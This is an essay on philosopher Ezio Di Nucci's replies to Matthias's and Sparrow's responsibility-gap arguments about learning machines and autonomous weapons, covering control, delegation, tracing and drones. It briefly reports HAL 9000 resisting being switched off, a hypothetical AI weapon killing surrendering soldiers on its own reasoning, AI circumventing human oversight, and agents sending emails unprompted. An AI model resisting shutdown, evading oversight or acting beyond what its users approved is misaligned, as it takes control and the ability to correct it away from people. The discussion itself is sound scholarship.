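# Ezio Di Nucci on responsibility gaps in autonomous and automated systems

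## The responsibility gap: the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system (a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step) causes harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci asks whether people who delegate a task to such a machine lose control of the task, and whether losing control would free them of responsibility. He argues that delegating a task need not reduce a person's control over it, and that people can be responsible for events they no longer control.

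Di Nucci took a doctorate at Edinburgh in 2008 and is Professor of Bioethics at the University of Copenhagen. The Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice's profile, *Prof. Ezio Di Nucci*, places most of his work between applied ethics and the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having it happen to you. His early writing on actions people perform without attention, such as the book *Mindlessness* (2013), led to *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), a paper with Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft. The two then edited the collection *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), which Di Nucci accompanied with a short post, *Are drones out of control?* (2016). Two narrower papers followed, *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* (2017) and, again with Santoni de Sio, *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* (2018), about a man who killed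 while sleepwalking. The book *The Control Paradox* (2020) is named after a puzzle about technology, which is that people often adopt a new machine to gain control over a task and then fear that it is taking control away.

### Culpability, liability and forward-looking responsibility

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. People who ask who is responsible may want to know who is culpable, meaning who can rightly be blamed for what happened. An engineer who knew that the car's cameras failed at dusk and released it anyway would be culpable. People may also want to know who is liable, meaning who has a legal or moral duty to repair or compensate for the harm, whether or not they are to blame for it. The manufacturer might owe the pedestrian's hospital costs even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Finally, people may want to know who has forward-looking responsibility, a duty to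 bring something about or to prevent it. The engineers had a duty to prevent such crashes before this one happened, and they still have it.

The debate about responsibility gaps is mostly about culpability. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) classify the founding arguments as arguments about culpability, and they give a driving example in which no one may be culpable. A driver relies on an automated system from a car manufacturer. A second company supplies the system's software, a third may supply machine learning, and data comes from other drivers' journeys. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. Any of these parties may contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.

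In a responsibility gap, an investigator who knew every fact would still find nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, contrasts this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had not checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. Several people were culpable, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. Developers would still have forward-looking duties in a responsibility gap, and according to the chapter these duties grow heavier as machines become harder to predict.

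### Matthias on machines that learn in use

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's principle that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she controls her behavior and its results. According to Matthias, the principle requires that she know the particular facts surrounding her action, and that she be able to form a decision freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

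With ordinary machines, the principle settles most cases. A manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the device will do, so that the operator can predict how it will respond. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. In a few accidents, nobody is responsible. For example, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks we would blame no one and society would absorb the cost.

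Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and steers around terrain that resembles the difficult parts. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing, which were not part of the original program. Matthias also gives everyday examples. An office elevator that adapts to traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. A robotic pet that has learned to gallop because galloping saves battery power runs into a child and injures it.

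Matthias traces these cases to programmers' gradual loss of control over what they make. In a conventional program, a person wrote every line and can find and correct every error. The programmer of a rule-based expert system no longer sets the order in which it runs, but anyone can still inspect the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so people have to infer its behavior from tests. Even tests are less reliable with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error while already in use, because what it has learned keeps changing. Its maker also has to permit errors, because the system learns by making them. A human supervisor can't solve the problem when the machine has better information than the person or works too fast to follow, as with the software that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor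 building.

Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over what such a machine does to take responsibility for it, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. He thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic, because simpler programs can't handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and he calls for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation.

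Matthias concedes in a footnote that an elevator manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* the elevators if the manual failed to warn of the dangers. The gap therefore covers the particular incident, but the manufacturer could still be blamed for deciding to put the machine on the market. In another footnote, Matthias considers the reply that makers can at least predict learning machines statistically. He answers that a figure such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against error. That is true, but he gives no further reason why responsibility should require a guarantee. A manufacturer with such a figure knows that some elevators will perform badly, though not which ones or when.

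Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, which makes the gap look wider than his argument justifies. A duty to compensate does not presuppose control the way blame does. In the first Mars case, for example, society pays for a loss that was nobody's fault.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Three years later Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made a similar argument about war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should put on trial when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine fully understood the situation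 and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten enemy troops who saw it.

The weapon in this example is the kind of future machine Sparrow is concerned with, one that acts on something like beliefs, desires and values of its own and revises them with experience. He thinks that "fire and forget" weapons, which only find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those that other long-range weapons raise.

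Sparrow agrees that we should blame the programmers if they were negligent. But if they told the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and its capacity to do so is part of what makes it autonomous. Sparrow compares holding programmers responsible for such choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

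Military forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow allows that the comparison with autonomous weapons may be close enough if their autonomy consists only in being hard to predict, but he thinks it involves more than that. The point of a "smart" weapon is that it chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci, in the introduction to *Drones and Responsibility*, report this as Sparrow's reason for clearing the officer. The more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to punish the officer for it. Much of the argument depends on the weapon being able to choose otherwise, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which it "could" do so remains somewhat mysterious.

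The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Docking a robot's wages, confining it or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered, and suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it later proved innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle should then trouble us as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

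Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how there can be no one to hold responsible for an act. A child soldier makes real decisions that the commander does not control, but does not understand their moral significance well enough to be held responsible for them. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will likewise be too independent for us to assign their acts to anyone else, but not developed enough as moral agents to bear responsibility themselves.

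A responsibility gap need not make a technology wrong to use, and Matthias does not conclude that it does. Sparrow adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be justly held responsible for the deaths that occur, and he concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He argues that killing people when nobody answers for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying culprits. Sparrow accepts that in any war some deaths will be accidents for which no one is responsible, but he rules out weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people they kill. He thinks deploying autonomous weapons would be unfair either to their potential victims or, if armies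 insist on blaming someone, to the officer who takes the blame. Requiring a human being to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communication links to push armies toward dropping the requirement.

Matthias and Sparrow differ on what creates a responsibility gap. For Matthias, it is enough that the maker and operator cannot predict or supervise what a learning machine does. Sparrow thinks that a commander may still be responsible for a machine that is merely unpredictable, as with artillery, and that a gap arises only when the machine is in some real sense deciding. An adaptive elevator would therefore create a responsibility gap on Matthias's account, but quite possibly not on Sparrow's.

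### The two arguments as one

Despite that difference, the arguments share a structure. The following is a reconstruction, in words that neither author uses:

1. Responsibility for an outcome requires control over it.
2. Nobody controls what an autonomous system does.
3. The autonomous system cannot itself be responsible.

Therefore, when an autonomous system causes harm, nobody is responsible for it.

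Matthias provides most of the support for premises 1 and 2, and Sparrow defends premise 3. Premise 2 is stronger than what either of them wrote. Matthias says that nobody has *enough* control, and Sparrow says that control shrinks as autonomy grows. Matthias also holds that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility," so if some control remains, the argument may show only that people are less responsible than they would be for an ordinary tool.

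Few participants in the debate dispute premise 3, at least for existing machines. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts it too, although it rejects the conclusion that autonomous systems must create a gap. Its grounds are close to Sparrow's, namely that there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's moral reactions cannot affect it. Feeling pain would not be enough, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day qualify, whereas Sparrow believes they never will.

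Di Nucci's work bears on the other two premises. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that people who delegate a task can keep control over the wider practice it belongs to. If they are right, premise 2 does not hold for autonomous systems in general. They also write that we may well be responsible for events "truly beyond our control" if some other condition holds, which contradicts premise 1 as stated. This second claim concerns responsibility directly, but the claim about delegation concerns only control, so it takes further argument to show that anyone is culpable.

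## Does delegating a task to a machine mean losing control of it?

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think a person can stop steering or monitoring something and still control it. The fact that people who hand over a task stop doing it themselves is therefore, in their view, a bad reason to believe premise 2, that nobody controls what an autonomous system does.

*Who's Afraid of Robots?*, by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, appeared in a collection on robots in film. It opens with HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At first HAL is an ideal colleague, fast, reliable and pleasant to talk to. Later it malfunctions, and when the crew decide to switch it off, it fights them for the ship and tries to kill them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio find the same mixture of hope and fear in the debate about military robots. Some people expect these robots to spare soldiers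 and civilians, while others object to leaving killing to machines. The two philosophers accept that delegation, which means handing over both a task and control of it, can be dangerous. But they deny that lacking direct control, the conscious kind a driver has when holding the wheel, is in principle a reason to be afraid.

### Control and controlling

The argument depends on distinguishing control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is the activity of steering or monitoring something while it happens. People keep their capacities when they are not using them, as a French speaker keeps the ability to speak French while she is silent.

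A person can be controlling something without having control of it. The authors give the example of a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that thieves have robbed it from underneath. She was controlling all night without having real control. The authors admit that intuitions about the case may differ, and one could say that she controlled the door but not the vault. They add that someone who can't play tennis won't control the shot, however hard he concentrates on the ball and his arm.

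People can also have control without doing any controlling. Adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps, and their control over those steps consists only in having mastered walking. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasts this with a mountaineer who has to think about every movement while crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind.

Delegation of this kind is usually a sign of competence. A skilled tennis player no longer looks at the racket, because she has handed that part of the task to automatic processes in her own body, which frees her attention for other things. As the authors put it, "more control, then, results in less controlling." They say this only seems paradoxical, because the player does less controlling while her capacity for control has grown.

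The distinction shows that people can have control even when nobody is steering, but not that anyone has it in a given case. The walker has control because the skill is hers. When people delegate a task to a machine, the machine performs the skilled part, so Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio need another explanation of how people keep the capacity for control.

### The office lights

They explain this with the example of a university department's corridor, where the lights go on automatically when someone walks through the door. The members of the department have outsourced monitoring the lights, but they have arguably gained control over their energy consumption, because a sensor makes up for people who forget to use the switch or can't be bothered.

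The authors draw a weaker and a stronger claim from such cases. The weaker is that people who outsource the activity of controlling need not end up with less control, and the stronger is that they may end up with more. The authors don't choose between the two, since either would answer a skeptic who rejects a technology merely because it takes direct control away. Both claims are modest, because they are compatible with many cases in which delegation does reduce control.

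Both claims also require that people keep overall control over the system that now does the work. In the corridor, overall control depends on being able to reverse the decision to automate the lighting. If the members introduced automatic lighting at a department meeting and could undo the decision at a later one, or call a meeting to do so, they control the lights. If university administrators introduced the lighting and the members have no influence on the decision, the members don't control it, even if they like it and it serves their purposes. On this view, control depends on a person's position in an institution as well as on the machine, so one group may control a device that another group only uses.

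One might demand more than a meeting, such as a button that switches the lights back to manual operation. The authors reply with the example of a guest who objects to the lighting on reasonable grounds, perhaps because a different system would use less energy. The members couldn't reasonably tell her that they could do nothing about it because the corridor has no such button. They would have to offer to bring it up at the next meeting. In a footnote, the authors concede that this intuition depends partly on the lights suiting everyone who uses them.

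They don't extend this answer to weapons. A political leader who approved autonomous drones but has no shut-down button no longer controls them, they write, though she may still be responsible. They give no general rule for when control requires a button, saying that exact criteria are hard to establish and may vary with the social and technological context. They also don't claim to offer a complete account of control.

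Timing probably explains much of the difference between the lights and the drones. A vote next month is soon enough to deal with lights that waste electricity, but too late to help people a drone is about to attack. Access to the decision lets the members control whether the practice continues, but someone can control what a machine does on a particular occasion only if they can intervene before the harm happens. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns particular occasions, so people could have overall control, as in the corridor example, and still lack the control he worries is missing.

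### Are machines different from bodies?

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio treat delegating to a machine as the same kind of act as delegating to one's own body. They consider the objection that a drone can short-circuit and go astray in a way that a person's legs cannot. They answer that bodies malfunction too, and that one could even argue machine failures are easier to predict, because people designed the machines but not their bodies. This is a good answer for a light sensor but a poor one for Matthias's learning machines, whose design does not determine what they will later do.

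Another objection is that we know our own bodies and minds with an authority we could never have about an external device. The authors doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between ourselves and our devices, and mention Neil Harbisson, an artist often described as a cyborg. They also point out how little people know about themselves. Their examples are Freudian slips and priming experiments, in which a cue influences people's behavior without their noticing. In one well-known experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words that reminded them of the elderly. A person can learn about such influences from published research, much as she can learn about a drone from its user manual.

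The authors know that other researchers have questioned whether priming experiments replicate, so they make this part of the argument conditional on the priming literature being sound and say that little depends on it. They are right, since slips and habits are enough to show that self-knowledge has gaps. But self-knowledge can have gaps and still be better than our knowledge of a machine. Someone who has walked for forty years has a long record of what her legs do, while the first users of a new learning machine have no such record.

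The last objection is that we can't learn anything about robots from something as simple as office lights. The authors agree that robots raise many further questions, and they don't claim that the analogy is enough. Later in the paper, they begin to work out where delegation should stop.

### From "may" to "normally"

Two years later, Di Nucci took a bolder position. In *Are drones out of control?* he responds to the fear that the immediate benefits of drones, such as safer soldiers, will lead armed forces to delegate more and more tasks until they lose control over decisions about life and death. He thinks the fear comes from a bias toward direct control, and defends three claims:

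1. Delegating control does not normally mean losing it or having less of it.
2. Delegating control normally results in more control.
3. Both of these hold whether one delegates to a person or to a system.

Di Nucci's stronger claim in 2014 was that delegation *may* increase control. In the later post, he claims that it normally does. At one point he leaves out "normally" and writes that delegating control does not reduce it at all.

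Di Nucci's main example is his bicycle, which is locked in the courtyard as he writes. He argues that he has no less control over it than if he had brought it into the office or spent the day watching it, because the lock does a better job than he could. He regards this as ordinary division of labor, in which the person who delegates saves time and attention, and the person or device that takes over does the task better.

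He also compares delegating control with delegating choice, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "choosing not to choose." People often let an expert or a friend choose for them because they lack information or fear making a mistake. Di Nucci argues that delegating control is a form of control, just as choosing not to choose is a choice. The comparison is not enough to support his conclusion, though. Someone who gives a trustee irrevocable power over her savings has made a choice, but afterwards she has no say in how the trustee invests them. Similarly, a person may exercise control by handing over a task and have none afterwards.

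The bicycle lock avoids this problem because the owner can reverse his decision. He has the key, he knows exactly what the lock will do, and he can see at a glance whether it is still closed. The post mentions none of this, but it explains much of why he seems to be in control. If the lock sometimes opened by itself for reasons nobody could work out, it might still protect the bicycle better than an owner who was busy upstairs, but we would be much less inclined to say that he controlled what happened to it.

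Di Nucci thinks drones increase control, but he does not conclude that the United States was right to use them as it did. By the Obama administration's count, its strikes between 2009 and 2015, some by manned aircraft, killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates of civilian deaths go as high as 800. Di Nucci assumes that many of these people would not have died if the United States had lacked armed drones, which make targeted killing more acceptable at home and abroad. This worry is consistent with his view of control, because it is about how governments use a capability they have gained.

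His 2020 book is about this apparent conflict. "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it," Di Nucci writes in the book, as quoted by van de Poel and Sand in *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023). He thinks this because software is better than people at controlling cars and much else. In the 2014 paper's terms, people cede controlling in the hope of increasing control. The book extends the paradox to representative democracy, where voters delegate power to politicians to be governed better and then feel powerless. Di Nucci suggests that this lack of direct control may help explain populism.

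The formula describes what people have to give up to gain the benefits of better control by software, but giving it up does not guarantee those benefits. They depend on whether the software is better at the task and whether the people who delegated the task can still take it back.

### When direct control is preferable

The 2014 paper describes two situations in which people should keep direct, conscious control. The first is when they have reason to think that the scripts guiding their automatic behavior may conflict with their general goals. A script is a learned routine, like the one that takes a driver toward the office on a Saturday when she meant to go to the beach. The second is when they have reason to fear that an outsider could take over their behavior and turn it against their interests. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that both considerations may apply to military robots, "with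 due caution." An enemy hijacking a drone's radio link would be an example of the second.

In *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017) show how badly things can go without direct control through the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who was acquitted after attacking his wife's parents while sleepwalking. Early on May 23, 1987, Parks got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometers to their house. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station and said, in great confusion, that he thought he had probably killed someone.

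The sleepwalker drove skilfully. He must have passed at least four sets of traffic lights, and he found the way because he knew it. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci therefore reject the traditional legal view that his movements were involuntary, like a reflex or an epileptic fit. They cite the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks the same kind of action script may underlie both sleepwalking and waking habits. On Levy's account, violence can occur when something interrupts the script and the sleepwalker takes the interruption for a threat.

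Someone walking along a pavement can start paying attention at any moment, for instance if a child runs in front of her, but Parks could not. He had the skills of an experienced driver, but he was not responsive to moral reasons against what he was doing. If we say that he lacked control, then control requires both skill at the task and the ability to stop when there is reason to. Likewise, people who rely on a skilled machine should count as having control only if they, or the machine, can respond when something goes wrong.

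### Machines that users cannot predict

Much recent writing on artificial intelligence describes delegation as a way of losing control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss. Passive loss occurs when people delegate important decisions to AI, for example because they face competitive pressure or strongly trust its decisions.

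Di Nucci could reply that handing over decisions is no loss if the AI makes better ones. But his argument assumes that people delegate because the system is better, and a footnote in the 2014 paper concedes that market pressure may be the reason instead. If a company adopts a system because its competitors have, the adoption is not evidence that the system is good at the task. The same pressure may also prevent the company from going back, even if, like the department with its lights, it is formally free to do so.

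*Human-controllable AI* (2025) also uses the phrase "control paradox," but to mean that AI systems are becoming so complex that attempts to control them may fail. Learning makes control harder still, because a system that keeps adjusting itself through interaction with its surroundings can change faster than people can follow, so they recognize what it did only afterwards.

People can have some control over a machine even if they cannot predict what it will do. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, a person can control a machine without dictating what it does at each step. Reliability can also be statistical, as when engineers aim for equipment to be working 95% of the time. Chin and colleagues add that control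 exists at different levels, and that people who lose it at a lower level may keep it at a higher one.

Matthias's adaptive elevators fit this description. If they reliably get people to their floors, the building's managers control the flow of passengers, even though they cannot predict which elevator will stop where. The weaker claim of 2014 is therefore true of at least some unpredictable machines. But the managers did not control the event Matthias asks about, the stranding of the executive.

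The claim that delegation "normally increases control" is harder to defend for such machines. It requires evidence that the machine achieves the user's goals more reliably than the user would. Past performance is weaker evidence of this for a machine that is still learning, or that someone has moved to a new setting, than for a lock, which will work tomorrow as it does today. The two conditions for keeping direct control are also difficult to apply. Under them, people should take over when they have reason to suspect that a script conflicts with their goals, but the owner of Matthias's robotic pet may have had no reason to suspect anything until it galloped into the child.

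AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer, raise the problem in everyday life. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students using the agent OpenClaw were surprised when it wrote files or sent emails without warning. The study compares this with Sarter and Woods's earlier finding that cockpit automation confused flight crews by taking correct but unexpected actions. General-purpose agents are harder to anticipate than cockpit systems because they can do more kinds of things.

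An agent's email can surprise the user without her having lost control, since it may be exactly what she needed. But if it is the wrong email, uninstalling the agent comes too late, because that only controls whether she keeps using it. To control what it sends, she would need to approve messages beforehand or limit what the agent can do.

Having somebody watch the machine will not always help either, as Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's guard example suggests. A supervisor who can't understand what a system is doing, or can't react before it acts, does not have control of it, even while carrying out the task of controlling it.

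Di Nucci's claim that delegation normally increases control is plausible for locks, light sensors and other devices whose behavior people know well. For a machine that its users cannot predict, the claim needs case-by-case evidence that the machine serves their goals better than they would and that they can stop it in time. Premise 2 is too sweeping, because people often control the practice in which an autonomous system works, and sometimes its results too. A narrower version still holds, namely that some of these systems cause particular harms that nobody could prevent once the system was running.

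## Can people be responsible for what they no longer control?

The first premise of the argument for responsibility gaps is that responsibility for an outcome requires control over it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reject this premise. They think people can be responsible for things they don't control, and can control things for which nobody should blame them.

Their example of responsibility without control is a political leader who approved autonomous drones and has no shut-down button. She may be responsible for what the drones do, even though she no longer controls them, because she had access to the decision to use them. Conversely, someone with a justification can have control without being responsible. A driver who steers into a parked car to avoid a child controls her car but isn't culpable for the dent. Such cases don't count against premise 1, which makes control only a necessary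 condition for responsibility. They still matter for the debate, because a person who deploys a machine may have a good reason for accepting the risk.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

The two authors say that people can be responsible for events beyond their control only if some other condition holds. For example, the person may have had some control over earlier things that could reasonably have been expected to lead to the outcome. Grounding responsibility in an earlier choice that the person controlled is called tracing.

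Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci explain tracing in their later paper on Kenneth Parks, the sleepwalker. Someone who gets drunk and then injures a pedestrian with her car is culpable, even if she was by then too drunk to drive properly. She could have chosen not to get drunk, and she knew or should have known that drunk people endanger others. She is responsible only because she was at fault earlier and that fault led, through her drunkenness, to the injury.

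Parks's case is different. He had debts, had tried to cover them illegally, and was due to talk to his wife's parents about it the next day. The stress probably helped bring on the sleepwalking, so his earlier wrongdoing was among the causes of the killing. But he could not have anticipated that it would lead to anything like that, and the authors conclude that tracing does not make him responsible. An earlier fault does not make someone responsible for a harm just because it contributed to it.

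Whether tracing refutes premise 1 depends on what "control" means. Matthias took the premise from Fischer and Ravizza, whose account of control over consequences is close to the condition that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio propose. As van de Poel and Sand report it, a person has "guidance control" over a particular consequence if she has guidance control over some act and can reasonably be expected to believe that the consequence will or may result. She has guidance control over the act if it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. She need not be able to stop the consequence once it is under way.

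By this definition, a leader who knew that the drones might attack civilians had control over such an attack. As Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use the word, she had no control over it but may still be responsible. The disagreement is mostly about what "control" means, and the argument for a gap fails in her case under either meaning. If control means being able to intervene, premise 1 is false. If it means guidance control, premise 1 may be true, but premise 2, that nobody controls what an autonomous system does, is false.

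### How much did the leader have to foresee?

The following example extends the authors' brief remark about the leader, but its details and verdicts are not theirs. Suppose the drones are meant to destroy military trucks, but one destroys a bus and kills the passengers, and nobody could have called the drone back.

In the first version, the leader had read a trial report showing that the drones mistake a bus for a truck about once in 200 encounters. She approved them anyway. She is culpable for the deaths unless she had sufficient justification. In the second version, nobody had tested the drones near buses, and she didn't ask. She did not foresee the mistake, but she should have, so she is still culpable.

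In the third version, the tests were thorough and included buses. The drone went wrong because the bus company had just covered its windows with a new reflective film, which confused the sensors in a way no expert would have thought to check. The leader chose to deploy the drones, but nobody could reasonably have expected this result, so tracing fails. If the engineers and officers have the same excuse, there is a responsibility gap.

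In all three versions, the leader has no control during the attack. The verdict changes only with what she could have foreseen. A responsibility gap therefore closes where someone knowingly or carelessly deployed a dangerous machine, and it may stay open where nobody could have foreseen the harm. In a doctoral thesis, Porter (2021) concentrates on unforeseen harms for a similar reason, because they support the claim that people lack the control and knowledge that responsibility requires.

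Machines that learn in use require a fourth version. The engineers tell the leader that the drones will sometimes make serious mistakes, but that nobody can describe these mistakes in advance. She can foresee that civilians may die, but not how. If she had to foresee the particular error to be responsible, she would not be responsible, and responsibility gaps would be common. If it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, she is in much the same position as in the first version. The second reading is more plausible, because a drunk driver can be responsible without knowing which pedestrian she will hit. It would make Matthias's gap much smaller than he thought, since anyone who releases a learning machine among people knows that it will make errors.

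Sparrow would reply that the weapon's own choice comes between the leader and the deaths. In the drunk-driving case, what the driver does while drunk makes no difference to her responsibility, and one might say the same about what a machine does once it is running. The comparison is imperfect, because the drunk driver is still the same person, whereas Sparrow imagines a machine with its own goals. But people can also be culpable for handing a gun to someone they know is violent. Sparrow himself accepts that people who deploy a weapon after being warned that it sometimes attacks the wrong targets take on the risk.

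Leaders seldom decide alone, and a minister might say that the cabinet would have approved the drones without her vote. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a similar case, in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two doses are enough to poison it. No single person made a difference, so Fischer and Ravizza's test implies that none of them is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think this is wrong and suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the person's act would have made the difference in some possible situation. They admit that this test may count too many people as responsible. But if something like it is right, the minister's excuse fails.

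### Known risks and due care

If foreseeing a kind of harm were enough for culpability, people who license medicines would be culpable for every rare side effect. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, uses medicines and bridges to argue that we can live with responsibility gaps. We hold engineers and inspectors to high standards of care. If they have met those standards and an unexpectedly strong earthquake brings down the bridge, the deaths are accidental and nobody is responsible. Müller says the same of patients harmed by a properly licensed drug, and sees no reason to demand more in war. He is replying to Sparrow's further premise that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

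The bridge and the drug are less alike than Müller suggests. Nobody foresaw the earthquake, but regulators know that the drug will harm some patients, and they approve it because it helps many more. They are not to blame because their decision is justified. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio allow for such cases when they say that we are not culpable for everything we control. The regulators can also explain their decision to a patient's family, so somebody can answer for it even though nobody is to blame.

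A leader who deploys drones with a known error rate is in the same position as the regulators, but she will find the risk harder to justify. Müller points out that each patient can expect in advance to benefit from having the drug available. The passengers on the bus, however, may have had nothing to gain from the drones.

### What remains when tracing fails

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci still consider Parks "marginally" responsible, because he is normally a competent moral agent and he himself performed the actions that caused the death, using his own skills and knowledge. In their view, strangers should not blame him and the state should not punish him, but his victims' family may feel some resentment, and he should try to make up for what he did.

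This is unlikely to help in the third version of the bus case. The leader did not carry out the attack as Parks carried out the stabbing. She is closer to the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, also discussed in the paper, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a special regret at having been the one who did it, but the paper treats his connection to the death as purely causal and weaker than Parks's. The drone cannot be responsible in the leader's place either. The paper groups intelligent machines with vicious dogs and small children, whose actions we may deplore even though they cannot be held responsible for them.

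### Drones and Responsibility

In the collection they edited in 2016, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci treat responsibility gaps partly as a legal problem. They ask how drones complicate prosecuting individuals for war crimes, and what changes in international criminal law and military practice might prevent gaps. They also ask when states may use drones, how people and drones should work together, and whether drones change our idea of responsibility.

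The editors did not write the eleven chapters and do not necessarily share the views in them. The editors' introduction reports Sparrow's reason for clearing the commanding officer of responsibility. Two contributors, Müller and Mukerji (2016, *Autonomous Killer Drones*), reject Sparrow's argument.

Dan Saxon, a lawyer, wrote the chapter on individual criminal responsibility and also covers the subject in his doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016). Serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and Saxon argues that prosecutors may be unable to prove one when weapons act too fast for people to supervise them. He does not want courts to solve this by stretching criminal law, because that would be unfair to the accused. He proposes designing weapons so that people and machines work as a team, which would make crimes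 rarer and easier to attribute. He also proposes holding states responsible as well as individuals.

Criminal law therefore leaves a wider gap than morality does. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, points out that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and nobody would then be criminally liable under existing international law. The leader who ignored the trial report was arguably reckless, but the one who failed to ask about buses may only have been careless, which would make her morally culpable but not a war criminal. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or 'out of' Control?*, applies a form of tracing to programmers, looking for those who could have foreseen the risk that a system would do something that amounts to a crime.

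Chantal Meloni's chapter is about targeted killings by states. According to Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci's introduction, she examines the court cases that followed the United States' killing of Al-Aulaqi and Israel's killing of Salah Shehadeh, and finds that domestic courts struggled to establish legal responsibility. These are not responsibility gaps in Matthias and Sparrow's sense, because governments chose the targets, but they show that someone can be clearly responsible for a death and never have to answer for it in court.

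The introduction also presents the view that ethicists should worry less about blame and concentrate on designers' forward-looking responsibility. Supporters of value-sensitive design, which takes moral values into account while a technology is being developed, hold this view. Van de Poel and Sand take a description of such responsibility from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. A person responsible for seeing that something happens need not do it herself, but she must satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. She can therefore delegate the task to a machine, but she can't release the machine and stop checking on it.

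Forward-looking duties also affect who is culpable later. After the first bus is hit, the designers know about the reflective film. If they fail to look into the accident and a second bus is hit, their culpability traces directly to that failure. Such gaps can close after the first accident, provided people can recognize the machine's errors when they recur.

### Drones make killing politically easier

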